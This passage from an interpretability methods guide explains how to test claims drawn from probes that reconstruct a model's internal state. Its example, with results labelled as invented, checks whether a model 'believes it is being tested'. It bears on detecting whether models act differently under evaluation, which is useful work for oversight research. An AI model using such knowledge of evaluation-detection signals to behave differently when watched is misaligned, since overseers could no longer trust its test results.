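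3. **Search for a distant second state with the same readouts.** Reversing the unmeasured part of the state always produces one on paper. A real prompt is more persuasive, so search a large collection for states with matching readouts, especially from prompts for which the claim is false.
4. **Predict held-out readouts.** Leave some readouts out, reconstruct the state from the rest and predict the missing ones. Include a different type of readout, such as distances to anchors, because a probe that nearly duplicates another is easy to predict.
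5. **Put the reconstruction back into the model.** Replace the original state with the reconstruction, then with the average state, and measure how far the output probabilities move each time. If D is the size of the change, the reconstruction recovers the share 1 − D(reconstruction)/D(average). Choose a position where the average state clearly changes the output, since otherwise the test can't distinguish good reconstructions from bad ones.
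6. **Repeat everything with controls.** Use networks with random weights, inputs with their words shuffled, and probes trained from new random seeds.

For the random networks, *Dead Salmons* gives a simple formula. If B random networks go through the same analysis and k of them score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (k + 1)/(B + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is 0.048. Rotating the states at random or resetting only some of the layers takes less compute, but each of these controls tests something slightly different.

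### An example: "the model believes it is being tested"

Suppose a laboratory has 50 probes for signs of testing, all trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chats. The probes read a state of 4,096 numbers at layer 20. In one conversation, all 50 scores are high. The laboratory reconstructs the state from the scores and reports that the model believes it is being tested. The results below are invented.

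| Step | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate set | 10,000 states from benchmark questions and ordinary chats | The conclusion covers only prompts like these |
| Singular values | 12 are above 0.5 and 38 are below 0.05, with errors of 0.1 per score | The 50 probes usefully measure about 12 directions |
| Second state | A pupil's request for help with a multiple-choice exercise has the same scores within error, but a cosine of 0.3 with the original state | The scores can't distinguish a test from homework in the same format |
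| Held-out readouts | 40 probes predict the other 10 well, but the reconstruction predicts distances to anchors no better than the average state does | The probes agree because they overlap |
| Back into the model | D is 2.0 for the average state and 1.7 for the reconstruction | The reconstruction recovers 15% of the effect on the output |
| Controls | Held-out accuracy is 97%, against 92% for the best of 100 random networks and 90% with shuffled words | Training adds something, but words and format account for most of the accuracy |

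The pupil's request is the strongest counterexample because it is a real prompt, not a test, yet it produces the same evidence. More probes trained on the same two groups of prompts probably wouldn't help, because they would learn the same difference.

The comparison with random networks gives a p-value of 1/101, so the laboratory has found something about the trained model. To find out what, it could train new probes on tests and non-tests in many formats and wordings, including homework. If these probes still detected tests, the laboratory could change the model's internal state along the probes' directions and see whether the model behaved as it does when someone tells it about a test. A positive result would establish only that the model has a state that distinguishes tests from non-tests and influences its behaviour, which is less than most people mean by a belief.

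The results in the table show at most that this conversation produced a pattern at layer 20 that is typical of benchmark questions, and that at least one ordinary request in the same format produces it too.
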